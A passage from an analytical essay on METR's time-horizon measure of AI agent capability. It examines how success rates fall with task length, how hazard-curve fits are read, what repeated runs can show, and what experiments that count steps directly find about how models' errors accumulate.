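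The choice of curve also matters. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks flatten the whole fitted curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results. Across other reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

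Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling decisions. shash42 pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of 1 to 2 hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes, partly because it failed all six tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If so, the model failed those tasks because of their subject rather than their length.

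### Other kinds of work

Tasks that take humans the same time can be much harder for agents in one field than in another. Agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks behind that estimate, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. A per-step error rate inferred from software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on other kinds of work of the same length.

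A time horizon can still be meaningful in a field where agents do badly, as long as longer tasks are harder for them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if this relationship is too weak, meaning that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. On METR's own tasks, doubling the length typically raises the odds of failure by about 82%.

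Video questions didn't meet that standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that the number of basic steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the video's length, because a question about a long film can be as simple as one about a short clip. On another benchmark, METR counted only the parts of each video needed to answer the question, but still found little or no relationship between length and success.

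Price has a similar problem in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid for them. o1's success wasn't significantly related to price, even though one would expect more expensive jobs to take longer. One of the main researchers behind METR's paper says the reason is still unknown. But video length and price are only substitutes for human time, since a person can skip through a video and a client may pay more for an urgent job. Human time itself might have predicted success better.

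The relationship can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on questions that take people longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored much higher overall, did not do much worse on those than on the quicker ones.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of jobs. They turned 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations into 12,078 written examples and had 41 models released between 2023 and 2025 answer them. People with experience in each occupation rated the answers and estimated how long the task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

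The models succeeded 60% of the time overall. From that rate, success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when human time was ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also reanalysed METR's original data and found that the relationship between human time and success was four times as steep there. The table shows the results on one scale.

| Tasks | Rise in the odds of failure when human time doubles |
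|---|---|
| METR's tasks, typical for a single agent | 82% |
| METR's tasks, as reanalysed by Mertens and colleagues | 38% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 28% |
| Personal care and service, the steepest of 22 job families | 12% |
| All the occupational tasks together | 8% |

The reanalysis of METR's data gives a lower figure than METR's own fits, probably because it combines weak and strong models in one curve. Every job family's figure is still far below METR's minimum. In half of the 22 families, the relationship between time and success was too weak to distinguish from zero. Some of those families had few ratings, but healthcare practitioners had over 5,000 and still showed almost no effect of time.

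When the relationship is this weak, time horizons are very sensitive to the chosen success rate and to small improvements in performance. In mid-2024, the best models had a 60% horizon of about 1.5 hours, but their 80% horizon never exceeded about 5 minutes during the study. Horizons doubled every 2.7 months, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues explain that when a success curve is almost flat, a small upward shift greatly increases the task length at which it crosses a given success rate.

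Nobody timed people on these tasks, and errors in the reported times would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical reported time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR's data, and they consider an error that large implausible.

The format of the tasks may explain more. Each example gave all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words without tools. A job that takes a person several days may involve meetings, searching through files and many drafts, but writing a short answer involves little of that. As with the video questions, human time could grow without adding many steps for the model. The study is therefore better evidence about single written answers than about agents that carry out long jobs.

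### Tracking progress with a rough measure

METR argues that human time can be wrong about many individual tasks and still track progress, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. Random errors of a factor of 3 or 4 largely cancel out over that range, and even a consistent error in the longest tasks has a limited effect. If the longest times were all three times too long, the range would be 11.7 doublings instead of 13.3, and horizons would have grown about 12% more slowly than the chart shows.

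This defence is weaker for recent progress. A rise from 1 hour to 12 hours is 3.6 doublings, but only 2 if the 12-hour figure should have been 4 hours. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no baseline times, so a consistent error in their estimated times could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's chart is also robust in an unexpected way. They rescaled their model's ability scores to fit on METR's chart, without using the curve to convert them into minutes. The scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own model's horizons did. A system's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little effect on it.

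Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's method may be measuring this general ability, a measurement that can be useful even if the conversion to minutes is wrong. shash42 likewise found that the models' overall scores and the task lengths were enough to reproduce the steady exponential trend. A METR researcher responded that the trend appears because models' scores have risen steadily on tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

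This supports using the chart to compare agents and follow their progress, but not to estimate how many steps an agent can complete. The minutes need to be accurate to convert a horizon into a number of steps, but not to show that one agent is more capable than another.

### Predicting success without counting steps

Human time could predict success perfectly for some reason other than the number of steps. METR's longer tasks also tend to be messier, so agents may fail more often on them partly because they get less feedback or have more ways to make an irreversible mistake. Human time predicts success more strongly on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects this is because the longer problems are harder in other ways. For example, a contest problem that takes an hour may require an idea that a five-minute problem doesn't.

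Mertens and colleagues describe a model that shows why the success curve can't settle the question. In their model, a task that takes a person time *T* has

*N* = *N*₀ × *T*^*γ*

steps. The exponent *γ* sets how quickly steps increase with time. A model can complete some number of steps before its first fatal error, and that number varies from attempt to attempt. If *σ* measures how widely it varies (on a logarithmic scale), the slope of the success curve is −*γ*/*σ*.

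A slope one-quarter as steep could therefore mean that *γ* is one-quarter as large. If *γ* fell from 1 to 0.25, a tenfold increase in human time would multiply the number of steps by 1.8 instead of 10. The same slope could also mean that steps are still proportional to time but *σ* is four times as large. Success rates and human times alone aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

A commenter on shash42's post gives the example of a calculator. Suppose it has an eight-digit display. It can multiply any two four-digit numbers, which takes a person 16 single-digit multiplications. It fails on any two five-digit numbers, which take 25, because the answer doesn't fit on the display. Human time predicts very well which of these problems the calculator will get right. But fitting the compounding formula to its results would give a per-step error rate, even though its failures have nothing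 to do with accumulated errors.

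## Can the fall in success with task length show how errors accumulate?

Suppose that, unlike the calculator, agents fail mainly because of errors at one step or another. The way their success falls as tasks get longer might then show whether the risk of an error grows or shrinks as a task goes on. A constant risk per minute of human time gives Ord's half-life curve. For a changing risk, statisticians who study how long things last before they fail often use the Weibull curve:

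S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here S(*t*) is the chance of success on a task with human time *t*. The scale *s* is the human time at which success has fallen to 37%, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard rate changes:

hazard rate = (*k*/*s*) × (*t*/*s*)^(*k* − 1)

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Each time *t* doubles, the hazard rate doubles if *k* is 2 and falls by 29% if *k* is 0.5.

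This describes an agent's progress through a single task only if tasks differ in nothing but length, so that an 8-hour task is a 1-hour task followed by seven more hours of similar work. In that case, a *k* above 1 would mean that agents become more likely to go wrong as they proceed, perhaps because earlier flaws get in the way. A *k* below 1 would mean that agents become less likely to go wrong once they get through the start, perhaps because they have understood the task.

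The table shows how much the shape matters for four agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | *k* = 0.37 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 74% | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 31% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 20% | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 99% horizon | 0.04 seconds | 3 seconds | 52 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

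### Hamilton's fit and Ord's change of view

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found a *k* below 1 for every agent. Leading agents had values of about 0.6 to 0.9, while METR's human baseliners had 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard rate overall but no lower *k* than weaker ones. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents make random errors throughout.

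The human figure is the less reliable of the two. It combines people of different ability, which flattens the curve by itself, as Ord noted in 2025. It also counts the failures that METR considers irrelevant. If someone gives up on a short task out of boredom, that lowers *k* but isn't evidence of how people's errors accumulate.

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate and that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, which is a special case of it, but Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. *k* had also stayed near 0.6 as models improved, so progress had come from a lower hazard rate at every length. Claude Opus 4.5's results remained puzzling because it had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary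 80% horizon. An unusually low *k* would explain this, but its *k* was similar to other agents'.

Neither analysis shows that the Weibull curve is the right one. METR's curve, called log-logistic when time is not on a logarithmic scale, fits about as well. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was better for seven models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. When METR (2026) left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results, the two curves did similarly well. They also give similar horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. After a correction for noise in the human times, its 50% horizon is 6 hours 49 minutes on the Weibull curve and 7 hours 38 minutes on the log-logistic, and its 80% horizons are two minutes apart.

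The Weibull and log-logistic curves give very different predictions for very short tasks. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic one. On both curves, the chance of failing a short task is roughly proportional to a power of its human time, but the fitted powers differ. Making a task ten times shorter cuts the failure rate by a factor of 4 if the power is 0.6, and by a factor of 10 if it is 1. This difference compounds as tasks get shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

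### The same curve from a different number of steps

Even if the Weibull curve were exactly right, a *k* below 1 would not show that steps become safer. The number of steps might instead grow more slowly than human time. Suppose that it grows as a power of human time, as in the model of Mertens and colleagues:

*N* = *c* × *t*^*k*

where *c* is a constant. If the per-step error *e* never changes, the compounding formula gives

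success = (1 − *e*)^(*c* × *t*^*k*)

This is the Weibull curve again, with the same *k* and a suitable *s*.

If a one-hour task has 60 steps, the agent in the table with a *k* of 0.6 has a per-step error of 1.15% on that task. It completes 6% of 10-hour tasks. If steps are proportional to time, a 10-hour task has 600 steps, and the average error per step must have fallen to 0.46%. If steps grow as the 0.6 power of time, the task has only about 239 steps, each with the original 1.15% risk. Success rates and human times are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

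If the number of steps grows as *t*^*a* and the accumulated risk after *n* steps grows as *n*^*b*, then *k* = *a* × *b*. A *k* of 0.6 could come from *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.5, which means that the number of steps grows more slowly than completion time, but each step is riskier than the last. The success curve can then seem to show a falling hazard rate even though the risk per step is rising.

The two OSWorld benchmarks suggest that the number of steps can realistically grow more slowly than human time. Tasks in the newer benchmark take humans 48 times as long as those in the older one, but agents take only about 11 times as many actions, so actions grow roughly as human time to the power 0.6. This exponent is close to Hamilton's *k*, probably by luck because the comparison is so rough, but the comparison does show that the departure from proportionality could be large enough to matter.

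### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make the hazard rate appear to fall, a problem long known in population statistics. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. Each person may become less likely to reoffend over time. But the overall rate would also fall if each person's risk stayed constant and some people had a higher risk than others, because the high-risk people would reoffend early and leave mostly low-risk people behind. If 80% of people have a hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest have 0.01, as in one of the paper's examples, the overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01.

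Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same effect. Suppose that, at every length, half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent's half-life is 30 minutes on hard tasks and 4 hours on easy ones, and its risk of failure per minute is constant within each task.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent risk in the next minute |
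|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 71% | 96% | 83% | 1.15% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 0.75% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 0.45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.30% |
| 8 hours | almost 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.29% |

The last column shows the apparent risk, calculated from the overall success rates alone. It falls by three-quarters because nearly all the successes at long lengths are on easy tasks, so overall success there falls only as slowly as success on the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the 15-minute and 8-hour results has a *k* of 0.70, within Hamilton's range for leading agents.

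Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay, but the 2026 post does not return to it. METR's tasks vary enough in difficulty to make it a serious objection. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that a sizeable proportion are about as hard as a typical task 22 times as long.

The explanation affects whether splitting a long task into shorter ones would help. Suppose an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If its risk of failure actually falls as it works, and all tasks of the same length are equally hard, then splitting a four-hour task into four one-hour pieces and giving each to a fresh run would cut the chance of success from 20% to about 6%, because every piece would carry the high early risk. Splitting would make no difference if the risk is constant within each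 task, and would help if the risk rises.

### What the curve can rule out

Zhao worked out exactly how much the curve can show about the risk within tasks. METR's curve can take the form

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. If *β* is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates reproduces the curve perfectly. That is the case whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio in METR's published figures for GPT-5 is 0.18, well below that limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is almost exactly at it.

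A slope above 1 would be more informative because, at least in Zhao's model, only a hazard rate that rises within tasks could produce it. But slopes are hard to estimate reliably. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 gives a slope of 1.11 on METR's original tasks and 0.79 on the enlarged suite.

Zhao's model gives each task its own multiplier on the hazard rate, which statisticians call its frailty. If these multipliers vary in the same way at every task length and the risk within each task follows a Weibull curve, as the model assumes, then a *k* fitted to the overall success rates is only a lower bound on the *k* within tasks. If the fitted value is 0.6, the true value could be 0.6, 1 or 2, but not 0.4, because mixing tasks can only exaggerate a decline in the hazard rate. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), yet the fitted *k* was 0.53.

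Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Measuring the same curve more precisely wouldn't show which is correct, because all three can produce it exactly.

### How repeated runs help

Running an agent several times on each task provides the missing information, if the runs are independent. If a task has a constant hazard rate, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would succeed on an equally risky task twice as long, because both are the square of the chance that one run succeeds on the original task. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average. In the example above, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed 6% of the time if the task is hard and 71% if it is easy. The average is 38%, which is also the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks.

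For other shapes, succeeding twice on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long, which is four times as long if *k* is 0.5 and 1.4 times as long if *k* is 2. The four situations below all have the same overall success rates as the earlier table at every length, including 55% on one-hour tasks, but they differ in how often two runs both succeed.

| Within and between tasks | Both runs succeed on a one-hour task |
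|---|---|
| Tasks of the same length are equally hard, and risk falls during each one | 30% |
| Some tasks are harder than others, and risk is constant during each one | 38% |
| Tasks vary more in difficulty, and risk rises during each one (*k* = 2) | 46% |
| The agent always passes or always fails any given task | 55% |

When repeated runs of the same task end in the same outcome more often, more of the overall curve must come from differences between tasks, and less of it can come from the risk of failure falling during a task.

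A rough calculation from GPT-5's results suggests that its risk rises with length, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits suggested. On METR's tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and had mixed results on another third. If it has a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed ones, two runs at the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. With constant hazard rates, GPT-5 should also succeed about 42% of the time at twice its horizon, but its success rate there is 36% on METR's curve. The curve reaches 42% at only 1.5 times the horizon, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.7.

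Nguyen and Fithian also model repeated runs as correlated, even after allowing for each task's difficulty, but they do not use this correlation to study how risk changes during a task.

### The prefix assumption

Repeated runs still don't directly show what happens as an agent works through a task. To interpret *k* as describing that process, we have to assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they make up the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't confirm it, because each task has only one length and the records show only whether the finished work passed.

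Suppose that an agent completes 80% of 10-step tasks and 50% of 20-step tasks, and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. With a constant risk per step it would have completed 64% of the longer ones. Two explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Correct through the first 10 of 20 steps | Then correct through the last 10 | Completes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk rises as the task goes on | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
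| Every step is harder when the task is longer | 71% | 71% | 50% |

The prefix assumption holds only in the first row. In the second row, the agent's risk stays constant during a task but is higher from the start in 20-step tasks. The final success rates alone give a *k* of about 1.6 in both rows. That value reflects a rising risk in the first row, but in the second the true *k* during a run is 1, and the remaining 0.6 comes from the effect of the task's length on the steps that both tasks share.

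Zhao proves that no statistical method can separate these explanations using final results alone, unless the results contradict the prefix assumption. Results would contradict it if, for example, agents succeeded more often on longer tasks. A steeper fall in success than expected doesn't contradict it, since a rising risk could always be the cause.

The assumption is doubtful for METR's suite because longer tasks there tend to be messier, so their early steps may well be harder than those of short tasks. Zhao also found that it failed in controlled experiments with two open models.

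### METR's runs analysed again

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's public records. The main results concern agents with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's own fits. Five agents met this threshold in the data for METR's original suite, and ten did in the data for the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

GPT-5's estimated *k* was 3.7 on the original suite and 2.2 on the enlarged one. Claude Opus 4.6's was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.4. Hamilton had found values below 1 using much the same data, but did not allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. The next table shows how many leading agents had a confidence interval entirely above 1 when Zhao varied the runs and tasks.

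| Runs and tasks included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All runs and tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks, with equal weight | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

Zhao separated batches because runs launched together might succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. This extra agreement would look like evidence of a rising risk. Zhao found no clear sign of it, but the test was weak, detecting a simulated within-batch correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids the problem, and the result still held on the original suite when this was done. On the enlarged suite, only five leading agents had enough pairs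 of runs from different batches.

The more serious weakness is that the result for leading agents disappears in Time Horizon 1.1 when the analysis is limited to tasks with measured human times. This doesn't show that the original result was wrong. A statistician who works with METR estimated, in a comment on Moss's post, that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Excluding the others removes most of the tasks that leading agents often fail, so the confidence intervals would widen even if the true *k* stayed the same.

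But the estimates of *k* also vary with the tasks included. Across the 20 agents in Time Horizon 1.1 that had enough data, the median *k* was about 1.5 with all tasks and 1.3 with only the tasks that had measured human times. For the 13 agents that Zhao could assess using only tasks with estimated times, it was 1.0. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the two sets of tasks may be responsible, but could not determine which.

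Errors in the human times would not necessarily weaken the case for a rising risk. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimate of *k* will be too low. Correcting for this raised the median *k* for leading agents on the enlarged suite from 1.9 to 2.3. If instead the true times scatter around the estimated ones, *k* is unaffected and the same correction would make it too high. Either kind of error is plausible because so many of the suite's human times are estimates.

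Zhao's method also requires the following:

- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs had nothing to do with whether the agent succeeded.
- Overall success follows METR's log-logistic curve.

The first is questionable for the same reason as the prefix assumption. The last conflicts with the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Dropping all tasks under 8 minutes removes part of that stretch, and the result still held for nine of the ten leading agents in Time Horizon 1.1. But when Zhao let the curve take any shape that falls with length, the confidence intervals became too wide to be informative.

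None of Zhao's hundreds of combinations of agents and settings produced a confidence interval entirely below 1. Zhao treats this as a failure to find a falling risk, not as proof that there isn't one, and many of the combinations reuse the same runs. The re-analysis therefore removes the support for Ord's 2026 conclusion, but its evidence for a rising risk is much more conditional.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, also used repeated runs to allow for differences between tasks. According to Zhao, who learned of it only after posting a first version of their own paper, it too reports values of *k* above 1 and states that METR's data can't verify its assumption that difficulty doesn't change with length.

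Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, while constant hazard rates would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio implies a *k* of about 1.6. But both studies use METR's runs, so their data are not independent.

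Researchers who already repeat their runs could test the prefix assumption by also using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording whether each run was still correct at a fixed point. In the 20-step example, checking the work after step 10 would be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

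## What do experiments that count steps directly find?

In an artificial task, researchers can fix every step in advance and know the right answer to each. They can see where a run first goes wrong as well as whether the finished work passes, and they can lengthen the task without changing its early steps. Most of these experiments also give the model the method and all the information it needs, so a failure can't come from an unwritten requirement. These experiments test whether a model can carry out a long series of easy steps without a mistake.

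### Risk over the course of a run

Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The models were open, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, far above the model's error rate on the first step.

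To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so longer text alone lowered their accuracy. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But even these models made more mistakes when the rewritten history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely next text will tend to continue a series of errors.

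Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first mistake, because there is no earlier mistake to influence it. If any error ruins the task, as in the simple compounding formula, only the first one matters. Self-conditioning could matter more in agent work, where an error stays in the agent's record even after the agent fixes it and might make later errors more likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate per step that would give this result if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

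| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied per-step error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. These results date from September 2025, and both models' developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models still do worse as steps are added, at least on a different kind of task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra's score was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. A constant error rate per step would also lower scores on longer sequences, so this drop doesn't show that the rate had risen.

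A single error rate can also hide several kinds of error that behave differently. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a short code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate instead.

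The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although a modest rise is possible. The error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Of 20 runs, 13 reached step 200 without a duplicate error, but only one reached step 400 without one. If the risk per step had stayed constant, eight or nine would be expected to do so.

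Later steps in this task require more memory, as they often do in real projects, so the rise doesn't mean that identical steps became riskier. The model missed repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often in the first half (7 of 120) as in the second (4 of 100). It often missed repeats from 150 steps earlier, nearly all of which fell in the second half, and repeats from 300 steps earlier, which could only occur there. It also flagged 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first, when it had seen fewer codes.

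### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's experiments test something more basic, the prefix assumption that a task's first steps are equally hard whether or not more steps follow. Zhao gave a model a starting number and two lists, *a* and *b*, and asked for a chain of results:

*x*ₖ = *a*ₖ × *x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ

If the starting number is 2 and the lists begin with 3 and 1, the first result is 7. If the next entries are 1 and 2, the second result is 9. All results stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic is easy. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and list entries.

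Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems and ran each problem eight times at each length. Zhao wrote down the design and main tests before seeing the results. The first three experiments used Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 573 did when the task continued to step 48. The average error rate on the same 24 steps rose from about 0.57% to 1.38% per step. Success was lower in the longer task for 65 of the 100 problems, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

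The other experiments found the same effect:

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Fall in success on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Second, with the pilot's settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second, with recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
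| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Zhao used longer tasks for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the model had made no errors in a trial in the first 24 steps of 48-step tasks.

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did almost as well on the first 18 steps of the longer task as on those of the shorter one. But on steps 19 to 24, runs that had been correct until then failed 1.8% of the time when the task was about to end and 13.4% of the time when it had 24 more steps to go.

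The risk also rose within each run. In the pilot, success through all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as safe as the first. So both of the possible reasons for a steep fall in success with length were present at once. For one set of runs, an analysis of final results alone gave a shape *k* of 7.45, while the records of individual steps within the 48-step runs gave 4.20. (A *k* of 1 means constant risk.)

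A model can be more likely to fail a step when it has other steps to do, even if none depends on another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points when it answered ten together. Accuracy fell further for most of the smaller open models. Nearly all the answers were well within the length of text the models can handle.

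A loss of 7 points is large if every answer has to be right. Suppose a model gets each question right 99% of the time when the question is asked alone. If that rate held when ten questions were asked together, and the errors were independent, the model would get all ten right 90% of the time. At 92% per question, it would do so only 43% of the time.

Li and colleagues found no loss on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. On other sets, each model tended to fail on the same questions regardless of group size, but those questions differed between models. The extra risk therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and can't be predicted from a description of the task alone.

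### Why a longer task makes a step riskier

In Zhao's experiments, a longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to write more results. To separate these changes, Zhao gave models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so Zhao also measured the effect of that sentence. The figures are percentage-point losses in success on the shared steps.

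| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| The extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole effect, and the request for more results made no clear difference, although the second experiment had found that the request had a small effect of 3.7 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half of the effect, and the request clearly mattered too. At the longer length, 69 of its 800 runs failed because they gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total effect would have been at least 22.8 points.

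The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than usually impairs a model's performance. The model may lose track of its position in the lists. Of its 100 first errors on steps 19 to 24 of the longer task, 74 were consistent with using a list entry one or two places away from the right one. This is weak evidence, because the results were limited to single digits and many errors would match a nearby entry by chance. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of the short task.

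Li and colleagues have a different explanation. The open models they studied spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions *k* grew, typically in proportion to *k* to the power −0.54. With ten questions, each one got about 29% of the reasoning it got when asked alone. Every question lost about the same share, so the easy ones suffered little, but the ones that need long reasoning no longer got enough.

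Shrinking effort can't be the full explanation, because in Zhao's chains the model wrote more per step in the longer task, 195 tokens instead of 144. When Zhao tested sums that didn't depend on each other, the model wrote slightly less per sum in the longer task, and success on the sums that appeared in both tasks fell by 3.6 points, as Li and colleagues would expect. Shrinking effort may therefore explain failures on collections of separate questions better than failures on chains.

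Extra text can also disrupt one part of a step while hardly affecting the others. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record in the ledger, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, though it had never failed without the text. Errors in the code and the sum barely changed. A list of the codes already seen cut duplicate errors to about a quarter, but it also broke the count in every run. When an exact reminder of the count appeared before each record, none of 20 runs had a wrong count over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, compared with 15 without the reminder. Agents constantly receive extra text from tools, so their risk of error at a given step may depend a lot on what has been added to their context.

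Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for long, repetitive tasks in general. At each point a model has to give weight to the few pieces of earlier text that matter, and they suggest that it always gives a little to irrelevant ones as well. These small errors add up as the text gets longer, but the model writes something wrong only when their total passes a threshold. For a task of length *c*, this gives

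accuracy = *P*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²))

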